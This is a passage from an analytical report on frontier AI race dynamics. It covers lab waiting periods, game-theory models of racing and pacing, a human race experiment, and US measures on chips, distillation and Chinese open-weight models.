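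Some companies' safety policies have allowed exceptions when a rival is careless. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and say publicly that it was adjusting its safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar exception, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the danger if a rival was already causing it.

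Under exceptions like these, one careless developer could cause others, including the leader, to weaken their safeguards. In Bostrom's argument, a careless rival has to overtake the leader to do harm, but under these policies it could do harm while still behind, as long as its model was strong enough to be dangerous.

### What a waiting period would cost

A company that can't use its newest model for research can still use the previous one, so research continues during a 60-day wait. But the wait applies to each new model, so the delays add up over a takeoff. In the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

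Lifland's group got results of similar size. It estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week pause in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic would continue its other research. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, from a model of events that have not happened yet.

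If one company adopted a 60-day wait and its followers kept their pace, the resulting 126-day delay would use up all of a four-month lead, or about half of an eight-month one. A 14-day wait would use up less than a third of a four-month lead. This may be why Anthropic has adopted only the shorter wait itself but wants a law to impose the longer one on everyone.

Critics who think the danger is extreme find even the longer wait much too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible choice is to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely dangerous AI. If so, waiting 14 days for each generation would add at most 12 weeks.

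A government could slow companies down much more by limiting how they use their compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use no more than 15% of their compute to make models more capable, and the rest for customers, safety research and other purposes. They estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. That is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China, but Larsen and Dean don't think it would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up a more lasting policy.

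### Do leaders overstate the constraint?

Leaders might be able to slow down without losing any of their lead. The budget calculation assumed that Alder and Birch have the same top speed, but leading American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Since research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, Parrack expects the American laboratory to do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good.

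On these figures, the American laboratory could slow to about 53% of its full speed and still match its Chinese rival's pace. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, which fits Parrack's numbers, that would require only 29% of the laboratory's research compute. It could use the other 71% for safety, security or customers without shortening its lead.

However, Chinese developers' measured lag has stayed roughly constant, when it should have grown if American companies were really advancing 1.9 times as fast. Copying may make up the difference, in which case an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers too. Or Chinese developers may use their compute more efficiently than Parrack assumes, which would leave American companies less room to slow down. The American advantage would also shrink if China pooled its compute in one project and the United States did not.

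Others think any slowdown is too dangerous. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that it would mean giving up a race the United States should be trying to win. But losing the lead for a month or two wouldn't obviously be a disaster. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination. Factories, energy, alliances and the ability to put AI to use also affect a country's power.

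Whether a leader can still slow down probably depends on how fast AI is advancing at the time, because a two-month lead matters far more late in a takeoff than early in it. A leader therefore gives up the least by slowing down early, although its safety researchers may learn more from the powerful models that come later.

China may also be less eager to take the lead than American companies assume. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that China was following a practical strategy of staying a year or two behind in models and getting ahead in robots, drones and other applications, and that its leaders didn't really believe in superintelligence. If that is still true, they would have little reason to rush past an American company that had stopped. But their view could change quickly if AI visibly began to transform research,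 so a leading company would be taking a large risk by relying on it.

Followers also share much of the danger. A developer that rushes ahead with a system it can't control may be among the first harmed. Bostrom noted that AIs copied from the same template might all have the same flaw, so a follower that builds on the leader's work may need the same repairs. Strong evidence of a flaw should then make every developer more cautious at the same time, which would bring the chance that all ten rivals hold back closer to 0.9 than to 0.35.

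In 2025 Amodei said that truly compelling evidence of danger might persuade the United States and China to pause, but that no such evidence existed yet. Since then, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei also thinks China might support safety testing, since it has its own reasons to fear AI-designed biological weapons. Lifland goes much further and wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious. He wants it to resume only if negotiations fail, and then as slowly as it can.

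Still, rivals can look at the same evidence and disagree about how dangerous it is to go ahead. The developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead, so facing the same danger doesn't guarantee that they will all be cautious.

Other frontier companies probably limit a single company's ability to slow down more than open-weight followers do. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a new model about every seven weeks. If Anthropic stopped for four months, OpenAI could take many of its customers long before Moonshot caught up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) blames the risk on a few lightly regulated companies racing for customers and investors, and points out that Anthropic is winning this race.

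Amodei told ChinaTalk that American law can reach all of these closest rivals, but not Chinese developers. If Congress slowed every American laboratory equally, none would lose ground to another, and the lead that mattered would be the one over China. On harder and private tests, that lead was roughly six to ten months in mid-2026, not counting unreleased models. A government could therefore gain considerably more time than any one company could.

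Commercial pressure may also be weaker than companies suggest, at least for short delays. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced its waiting period, though they had fallen the week before and the wait was only two weeks. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. OpenAI was still at the frontier in November 2026.

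## What do models and experiments say about races with close followers?

Whether a leader can slow down without being overtaken depends on how its rivals would react. Economists and AI researchers have tried to work this out with game theory, which analyzes what each competitor should do given what it expects the others to do. They usually look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own. Nobody has tested these models on real AI companies, so they are mainly useful for showing which assumptions lead to which conclusions.

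### A race in which cutting corners can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

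A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose Alder's capability exceeds Birch's by Δ and Alder chooses safety s. Birch could still win by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to it. If Birch lets Alder win, it gets (1 − e)s. These are equal when

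s = Δ/e.

Alder can't be any safer than this without tempting Birch to overtake it. In this model, a close follower therefore makes disaster much more likely. At e = 1, Alder can keep the chance of disaster down to 20% if the gap is 0.8, but only to 90% if the gap is 0.1.

The table shows the chance of disaster at maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

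| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous with more teams. A team that cuts its precautions bears the extra risk only if it wins, which is less likely when there are more teams. The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to make up for it, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts them to stay ahead.

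Extra teams can lower the risk of disaster instead of raising it when skill matters much more than cutting corners. At μ = 10, if each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take big risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

All of these results depend on the assumption that each team chooses its safety level once. Real developers watch each other for years and can change their safety levels when a rival does.

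### A race in which the leader can wait

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) at every moment. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm goes above it, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

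In one possible equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the follower races until it catches up. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, then stops until the follower or the threshold reaches it. If the threshold reaches it first, the leader moves with the threshold at speed g while the follower closes the rest of the gap. Once both firms are level and on the threshold, they continue at speed g.

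In the pacing equilibrium, Birch also slows down once it catches up with Alder, because a disaster would harm Birch as much as Alder. Alder gives up its lead, but the race becomes safer. If we instead think of a lead as the time Alder has to slow down, that time runs out when Birch catches up.

Pacing works only if the danger is great enough. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises, with α greater than β. The effective hazard, λ, is the constant rate of disaster that would be as bad for a firm as the changing risk it would face if both firms raced from the threshold. There are three cases.

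| Level of risk | Condition | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Low | λ < (1 − g)(α − β) | The firms race, and lasting pacing is impossible |
| Intermediate | (1 − g)(α − β) ≤ λ ≤ (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| High | λ > (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this cutoff, racing pays better even after accounting for the risk of disaster. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down at least briefly, even if its rival never does.

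In the intermediate case, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, where the hazard of 0.9 lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. If the rival will always race, the leader earns 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.345 by racing immediately, so it races. If the rival will pace once they are level, the leader prefers to wait. Faster safety progress makes waiting easier to sustain. Raising g to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2.

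However, the pacing equilibrium doesn't help firms that are already far above the threshold. Safety would take so long to catch up, with the risk of disaster continuing throughout, that the leader prefers to keep racing. The model also assumes that both firms know where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about how much capability is safe, and a firm that puts the threshold higher than its rival does would keep racing after the rival had stopped.

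### How hidden progress makes pacing harder

To allow for unreleased models, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay L between developing a capability and deploying it, and a rival sees it only on deployment. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains 1 − g on the rival in each unit of time. When the rival finds out, the cheater is ahead by

L × (1 − g).

If the delay is four months and g = ½, the cheater's advantage equals two months of progress at full speed. The rival will then race as well, but it can't make up the lost progress.

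Pacing fails at any delay if the hazard is low, and survives any delay if the hazard is high enough. In between, it survives only if the delay is no longer than some limit L*. In the example above, with a constant hazard above the threshold and a discount rate of 3, L* is 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. So when the hazard is moderate, even a little secrecy can break an arrangement that would otherwise have held.

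Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting evaluators such as METR work inside them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowing more about rivals made things worse. The results differ because teams in that model choose only once, so they can use news of a close rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that can react later can also use the news to catch a cheater, and rivals know this before they decide whether to cheat. Real developers can react, so the case for openness about progress seems stronger than the case for ignorance, at least if they can react quickly.

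### The price of a month's delay

Gan adds rival laboratories to the 18-month takeoff model that we used to compare Alder and Birch. Each lab spends 5% of its compute on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stood to gain. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and labs that finish earlier are more likely to win it.

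Delay has a benefit in this model because safety knowledge builds up month by month. Write V for the reduction in cumulative hazard if every lab took one more month. (Cumulative hazard adds up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the whole takeoff.) A lab deciding for itself accepts the month only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much value a lab loses by getting its payoff a month later. The contest sensitivity κ measures how much a head start helps, with each month multiplying a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. The prize's share of the industry's total value at the end of takeoff is π.

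The formula comes from comparing what a lab gains and loses by delaying alone. The lab reduces only its own part of the danger, so it gains V/N. It loses r because its payoff comes later, and κ(N − 1)π/N because its chance of winning the prize falls. Multiplying each term by N gives the condition above.

With Gan's values of N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the lab requires

3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%.

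If a common rule made all three labs wait together, no lab's odds would change and the labs would get the full reduction in hazard. They would then accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25%, one thirty-third of what they would require without the rule. Gan works out how this difference affects a takeoff.

| Who sets the pace | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
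|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The row for three racing labs is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose κ so that three labs would race at that speed. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how dangerous a real race is, but it shows how strongly the outcome could depend on who sets the pace. Under the common rule, labs almost stop capability research, but takeoff still ends within six years because their compute doubles every six months.

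A common rule helps less if AI is less dangerous to begin with. When Gan assumes that a race has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, the common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%. A racing lab then accepts a month's delay only if it cuts the risk by at least 1.7%, still about seven times the reduction the common rule requires.

Other assumptions matter even more. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, going slower would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down. A faster takeoff also makes labs race harder. If takeoff at the original speed took 12 months instead of 18, and each month of lead were worth as much as before, all three labs would spend the maximum on capability research.

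### What one lab can achieve alone

Gan finds that if one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its compute, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

The rivals might not slow down at all. Gan shows that when one of N labs makes a small cut, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is worth less. With three labs, the threshold is three. Gan assumes exactly that ratio, so a small cut has no effect on the rivals in the model. Nobody has measured the ratio for real companies.

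Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about restraint by one firm. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, they model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, a firm that convincingly commits to more caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing if outsiders can't see a company's internal models.

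Spending more on safety doesn't fully solve the problem either, because labs respond by racing faster. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs increase capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. This is one reason Gan expects the White House accord, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

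### What if every lab published everything?

Bostrom argued that openness tightens the race by bringing more rivals close to the leader. Gan argues the opposite for an extreme form of openness, claiming that if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, they would all slow down to the pace of the common rule.

The reasoning is fairly simple. When labs keep their findings private, extra research brings Alder's own finish forward, and Alder gets the benefit of finishing earlier as well as a better chance at the prize. When all three labs publish everything, they share one frontier. The research that would have brought Alder's finish forward by a month now brings everyone's forward by a third of a month. Alder gains r/3 from the earlier payoff and nothing in the contest, because its rivals move forward with it. Its research also adds V/3 to the danger that all three face. So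 the extra research is worthwhile only if

r/3 > V/3, or r > V.

The labs would apply this same test under a common rule. With Gan's numbers, takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

Most of this improvement comes from removing the contest. If labs kept separate frontiers but a head start no longer affected who won the prize, they would spend 0.33% of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. We saw a similar effect in Aghion and colleagues' model of innovation, where very easy copying slowed progress at the frontier by making discoveries unprofitable. Economists normally consider this slowdown a drawback of copying, but it becomes a benefit if the frontier is moving dangerously fast.

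Gan and Bostrom agree that openness shortens leads. They disagree because they make different assumptions about what a team can win with a short lead. Bostrom imagines a final stretch in which a team can still get ahead by skipping safety work, and getting ahead matters enormously. Gan's complete openness has no such stretch because nothing stays private. In the formula s = Δ/e, Δ is zero when the top two teams are exactly equal, and the winner takes no precautions because skipping safety work is the only way to win. Gan's labs are also exactly equal, but because they share everything, no lab can win by going faster, so none of them hurries.

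### Why partial openness could backfire

Real releases fall far short of Gan's ideal. Gan notes that they come late, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever domestic labs publish.

Delaying publication restores part of the contest. A lab that publishes everything four months late still has a reason to hurry, because with κ = 0.075, a four-month head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^0.3, or about 1.35.

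Private research matters even more now, because the leaders publish little about their best methods. When Moonshot publishes a model that is months behind the frontier, OpenAI and Anthropic can study it while keeping their own discoveries private, and they continue to race each other.

If American labs published all their findings to each other, Chinese labs could use them without publishing their own, and could then get ahead. Gan's result depends on assuming that they can't get ahead, and the model leaves foreign rivals out of the open case. Limiting publication to domestic labs would require some way of keeping the findings from everyone else.

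Partial openness could therefore speed up the race, as Bostrom feared, by adding competitors without removing the prize. Suppose open-weight models help a fourth lab reach the frontier while all four keep their latest work secret. In Gan's model, the reduction in hazard that a lab requires to justify a month's delay rises from 8.3% to 10.6%, and takeoff shortens from 18 months to 14.6. Gan doesn't calculate how much openness it would take to slow the race instead.

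Even complete openness may not slow the race if one lab cares much less about catastrophe. If one of three labs ignores the danger and spends the maximum 95% of its compute on capability research, while the other two stop such research entirely, the average across the three is still about 32%. In Gan's equations, that average gives a takeoff of about 21 months instead of 69, and because the findings are public, the careless lab advances every lab's frontier. Today's open-weight releases are much closer to partial openness than to the complete openness Gan treats as ideal, so they give little reason to expect a slower race.

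### People playing the race

All of these models assume that competitors calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reported how people played a simple race. The researchers recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and earned 0.6 or 1 unit, while Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps and earned 2 or 2.4 units.

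The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, but might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group. The loser kept the earnings from each round and had no risk of a setback.

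Neither of the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance held up. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then did an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people to look for other patterns, which could more easily be coincidences.

The clearest pattern was that players responded to their opponents. In the fullest analysis, when both players had been choosing Safe and one switched to Unsafe, the odds that the other would choose Unsafe in the next round rose by about 80%. Simpler versions gave effects at least as large. But a different, preregistered analysis found an increase of only about 33%, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

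People who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weaker, and the paper's title overstates it. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first move (p = 0.11). If the player had just chosen Unsafe, being behind slightly lowered the estimated odds of choosing it again.

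The rules may also have encouraged people who were far behind to choose Unsafe, because only winners could suffer a setback and they had almost no chance of winning. In AI development, a disaster that harmed everyone would harm a follower too, whether the leader or the follower caused it. The experiment doesn't test how people behave when they share the danger, which is the situation in all the models above.

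Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models and extended it to groups of up to five. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, they report that the models reacted differently to being ahead or behind, and that Unsafe choices didn't rise steadily as the group grew. Some models could recall the rules but struggled to track the race or calculate payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence about how companies would behave. Still, the results don't support the idea that being behind, or having more rivals, always makes players less careful.

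### Which conclusions survive a change of assumptions?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues support the claim that more competitors make a race more dangerous, though the claim is less certain than it seems. They find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each firm expects that reaching the goal would do it more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

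But an earlier paper by one of the same economists found the opposite. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each competitor decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning, but the loosest restrictions anyone chooses determine the risk of catastrophe. With many competitors, a slight loosening is unlikely to change who wins, so there is less temptation to loosen. That temptation is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of competitors, which gives 0.25 for two competitors and 0.16 for five. Two competitors are therefore the worst case, provided that even the most reckless one values winning less than it fears catastrophe.

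Gan's figures for two, three and four labs assume that the industry's total danger at any given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. The result also weakens if each new lab adds its own danger instead. Labs may then spend less on capability research as their number grows, although the total danger still rose in every case Gan calculated. More followers probably add to the danger, but the models differ on why, and on whether each developer becomes more reckless.

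The danger of having a close follower depends on whether developers can adjust later. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose once whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. When the countries are nearly level, they tend to race, because each fears that the other will get there first. With a larger gap, the frontrunner may pause while the other country races in the hope of overtaking it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader also waits while the follower races, but the follower can slow down once it catches up. Because the firms can keep responding to each other, the same behavior is part of a safer equilibrium rather than a threat.

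Greater fear of catastrophe generally makes restraint easier. Roussel and colleagues find that both countries pause if they think losing control of AI would be bad enough, even if they care only about themselves. But Polborn shows that everyone drops all restrictions if a small technological edge nearly guarantees victory, even if they value winning far less than they fear catastrophe.

The most reliable conclusion is that developers take more risks when getting ahead is worth more. Greater enmity increases risk-taking in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and a larger winner's advantage does the same in Roussel and colleagues' model. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a head start on the contest stretches takeoff from 18 months to 29 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the more firms' profits depend on their own capability, the greater the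 danger must be before they will pace their development. A follower four months behind is therefore much more dangerous if a four-month lead could decide who dominates the world than if it only wins some customers for a while.

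## Could limits on chips, distillation or open releases change the lead?

Governments can try to lengthen a lead, though they may not be able to change how much it is worth. They can restrict followers' access to chips, stop them from training on the leader's answers, or limit who may publish or use open-weight models. They can also require safety tests, which might keep dangerous models from spreading but wouldn't slow followers down. The US government considered all of these measures in 2026, and the debate became much more heated after Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

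### The dispute over Kimi K3

Days after the July announcement, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China's lag had shrunk from six to eight months to "a matter of weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). His estimate was roughly right on the Artificial Analysis index, but not on the ECI or on the hacking tests that the American and British governments published the following week.

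On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some officials wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models and had tried before. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked these plans, but some of those officials had since left.

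Four days later, 77 companies and other organizations published their letter against restrictions. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that senior officials had debated sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The officials backed off for the time being after the outcry from Silicon Valley.

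The administration then tried to separate open models from the copying of closed ones. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, praises distillation that produces smaller, more efficient models and condemns covert, industrial-scale distillation. The White House's August framework for reviewing models before release is voluntary and does not apply to released open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. In November, the government tightened its chip controls instead.

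### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published two months before Kimi K3, argues for a longer American lead and describes two possible futures. In one, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupts large-scale distillation, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. If an American laboratory then made a leap as large as Mythos Preview, China would have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind, a gap China makes up for by adopting AI faster in its economy and army.

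Anthropic considers the second future more dangerous partly because companies in a close race would feel pressure to release models with fewer checks, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers already take fewer precautions. By 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

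In July, Amodei wrote that China can't build stronger models than America's without American chips, and that distillation can help it get close but not catch up. He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, because Anthropic doesn't expect legitimate American businesses to be the ones misusing AI. He asked instead for chip controls, safety tests and action against distillation.

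We can use the earlier spending model to check whether a lead of 12 to 24 months is realistic. In that model, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. If a policy divides a follower's effective compute by k, it eventually adds

extra lag in months = 12 × log k ÷ log 14.

The table starts from a lag of eight months, the middle of the range on private tests.

| Cut in the follower's effective compute | Extra lag | Total lag |
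|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 11 months |
| 4-fold | 6 months | 14 months |
| 8-fold | 9.5 months | 17.5 months |
| 30-fold | 15.5 months | 23.5 months |

Suppose chip controls halved a follower's compute and better defenses removed a fourfold saving from distillation (the invented figure used earlier). Together they would cut the follower's effective compute eightfold, which would put the lag well inside Anthropic's range. The top of that range looks much harder to reach. These numbers are rough, and followers would also respond by looking for more efficient methods.

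The longer lead would also take time to appear. A lead can't grow by more than one month per month, even if the follower stops. If it is eight months in December 2026, it can't reach 12 months before April 2027 or 24 months before April 2028. If followers continued at half speed, it wouldn't reach 24 months until August 2029. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, much of the extra lead would come after takeoff had begun.

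### Chip controls

Chip controls affect nearly every way of catching up, since even a company that distills has to train on the answers it collects.

Until November 2026, American law restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not their rental, so Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that such chips were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

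A new rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Cornelißen puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100s, which is less than 1% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, unless the buyer is American-owned.

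Restricting rentals can work faster than restricting sales, because a company that has bought a chip can keep using it for years. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to people familiar with its plans cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Even if each new model were still two months behind at release, Moonshot's average lag would rise from five months to eight, unless it released smaller updates in between.

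Smuggling is one way the controls could fail. Anthropic's May essay cites federal charges against three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If the new threshold applies to each data center separately, a company could also spread its work over many small sites. This would be harder for a large training run than for reinforcement learning, where separate machines can generate the model's attempts at tasks.

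Critics cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* object that cutting China off from American chips mainly helps its own chip industry grow. Anthropic thinks that industry is too far behind to matter soon, and cites a forecast that Huawei's output will halve relative to Nvidia's in 2027. Both could be right, since controls might lengthen the American lead if takeoff comes within a few years but shorten it if takeoff comes much later.

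### Action against distillation

On April 23, 2026, the White House science office issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on the distillation of American models. In it, the office accused groups based mainly in China of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Kratsios, who signed the memorandum, promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate their defenses and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable, but he announced no penalties. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the policy institute IAPS, calls for specific accountability mechanisms and for policies that address distillation and chip access together.

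A House committee had approved a tougher bill the day before. It would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible, and would create a public list of them. The president could freeze their property but wouldn't have to. Just Security's article defends this discretion because it lets the government threaten a penalty and then withhold it if the company stops.

Laws like this take months or years, but the leading laboratories can close an account or change their service in days. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which had helped distillers extract Claude's reasoning, according to Zhou. There are early signs that such defenses work. The Business Times reported that Z.ai delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved.

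That evidence comes from one anonymous source, and GLM-5.5 could be late for ordinary reasons, such as its size. It has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.ai had been building on. On November 23, Z.ai also released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models three or four times as large. If that is true, Z.ai found another way to improve its models while under pressure.

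Followers can also switch to distilling another company's models. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, writes that Moonshot did so after OpenAI and Anthropic cut off its access. A joint defense would make this harder, but companies are unsure how much antitrust law lets them tell competitors about fake accounts and new attack methods. Just Security's article suggests an official statement like the one that reassured companies about sharing cybersecurity information in 2014.

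Even a joint defense may come too late. Anthropic admits that it can often identify accounts distilling its models only after they have collected a lot of data, according to PPC Land. Once one Chinese developer has distilled a model and published the result, others can learn from it without contacting an American company, and sanctions on the original distiller would do little to stop them.

### Limits on open release

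A US ban on using Chinese models would barely slow the companies that build them. It would mostly affect American developers, such as Thinking Machines, that train on the outputs of Chinese open models. Moonshot would lose some American customers, but it often earns nothing when an American company runs its weights.

The US government could quickly stop American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models, but finding the copies that people have already downloaded would be much harder. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests that downloads could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, compares the problem with that of removing Huawei and ZTE network equipment, for which Congress set aside $5 billion. Models would be harder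 to find than equipment on a cell tower, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

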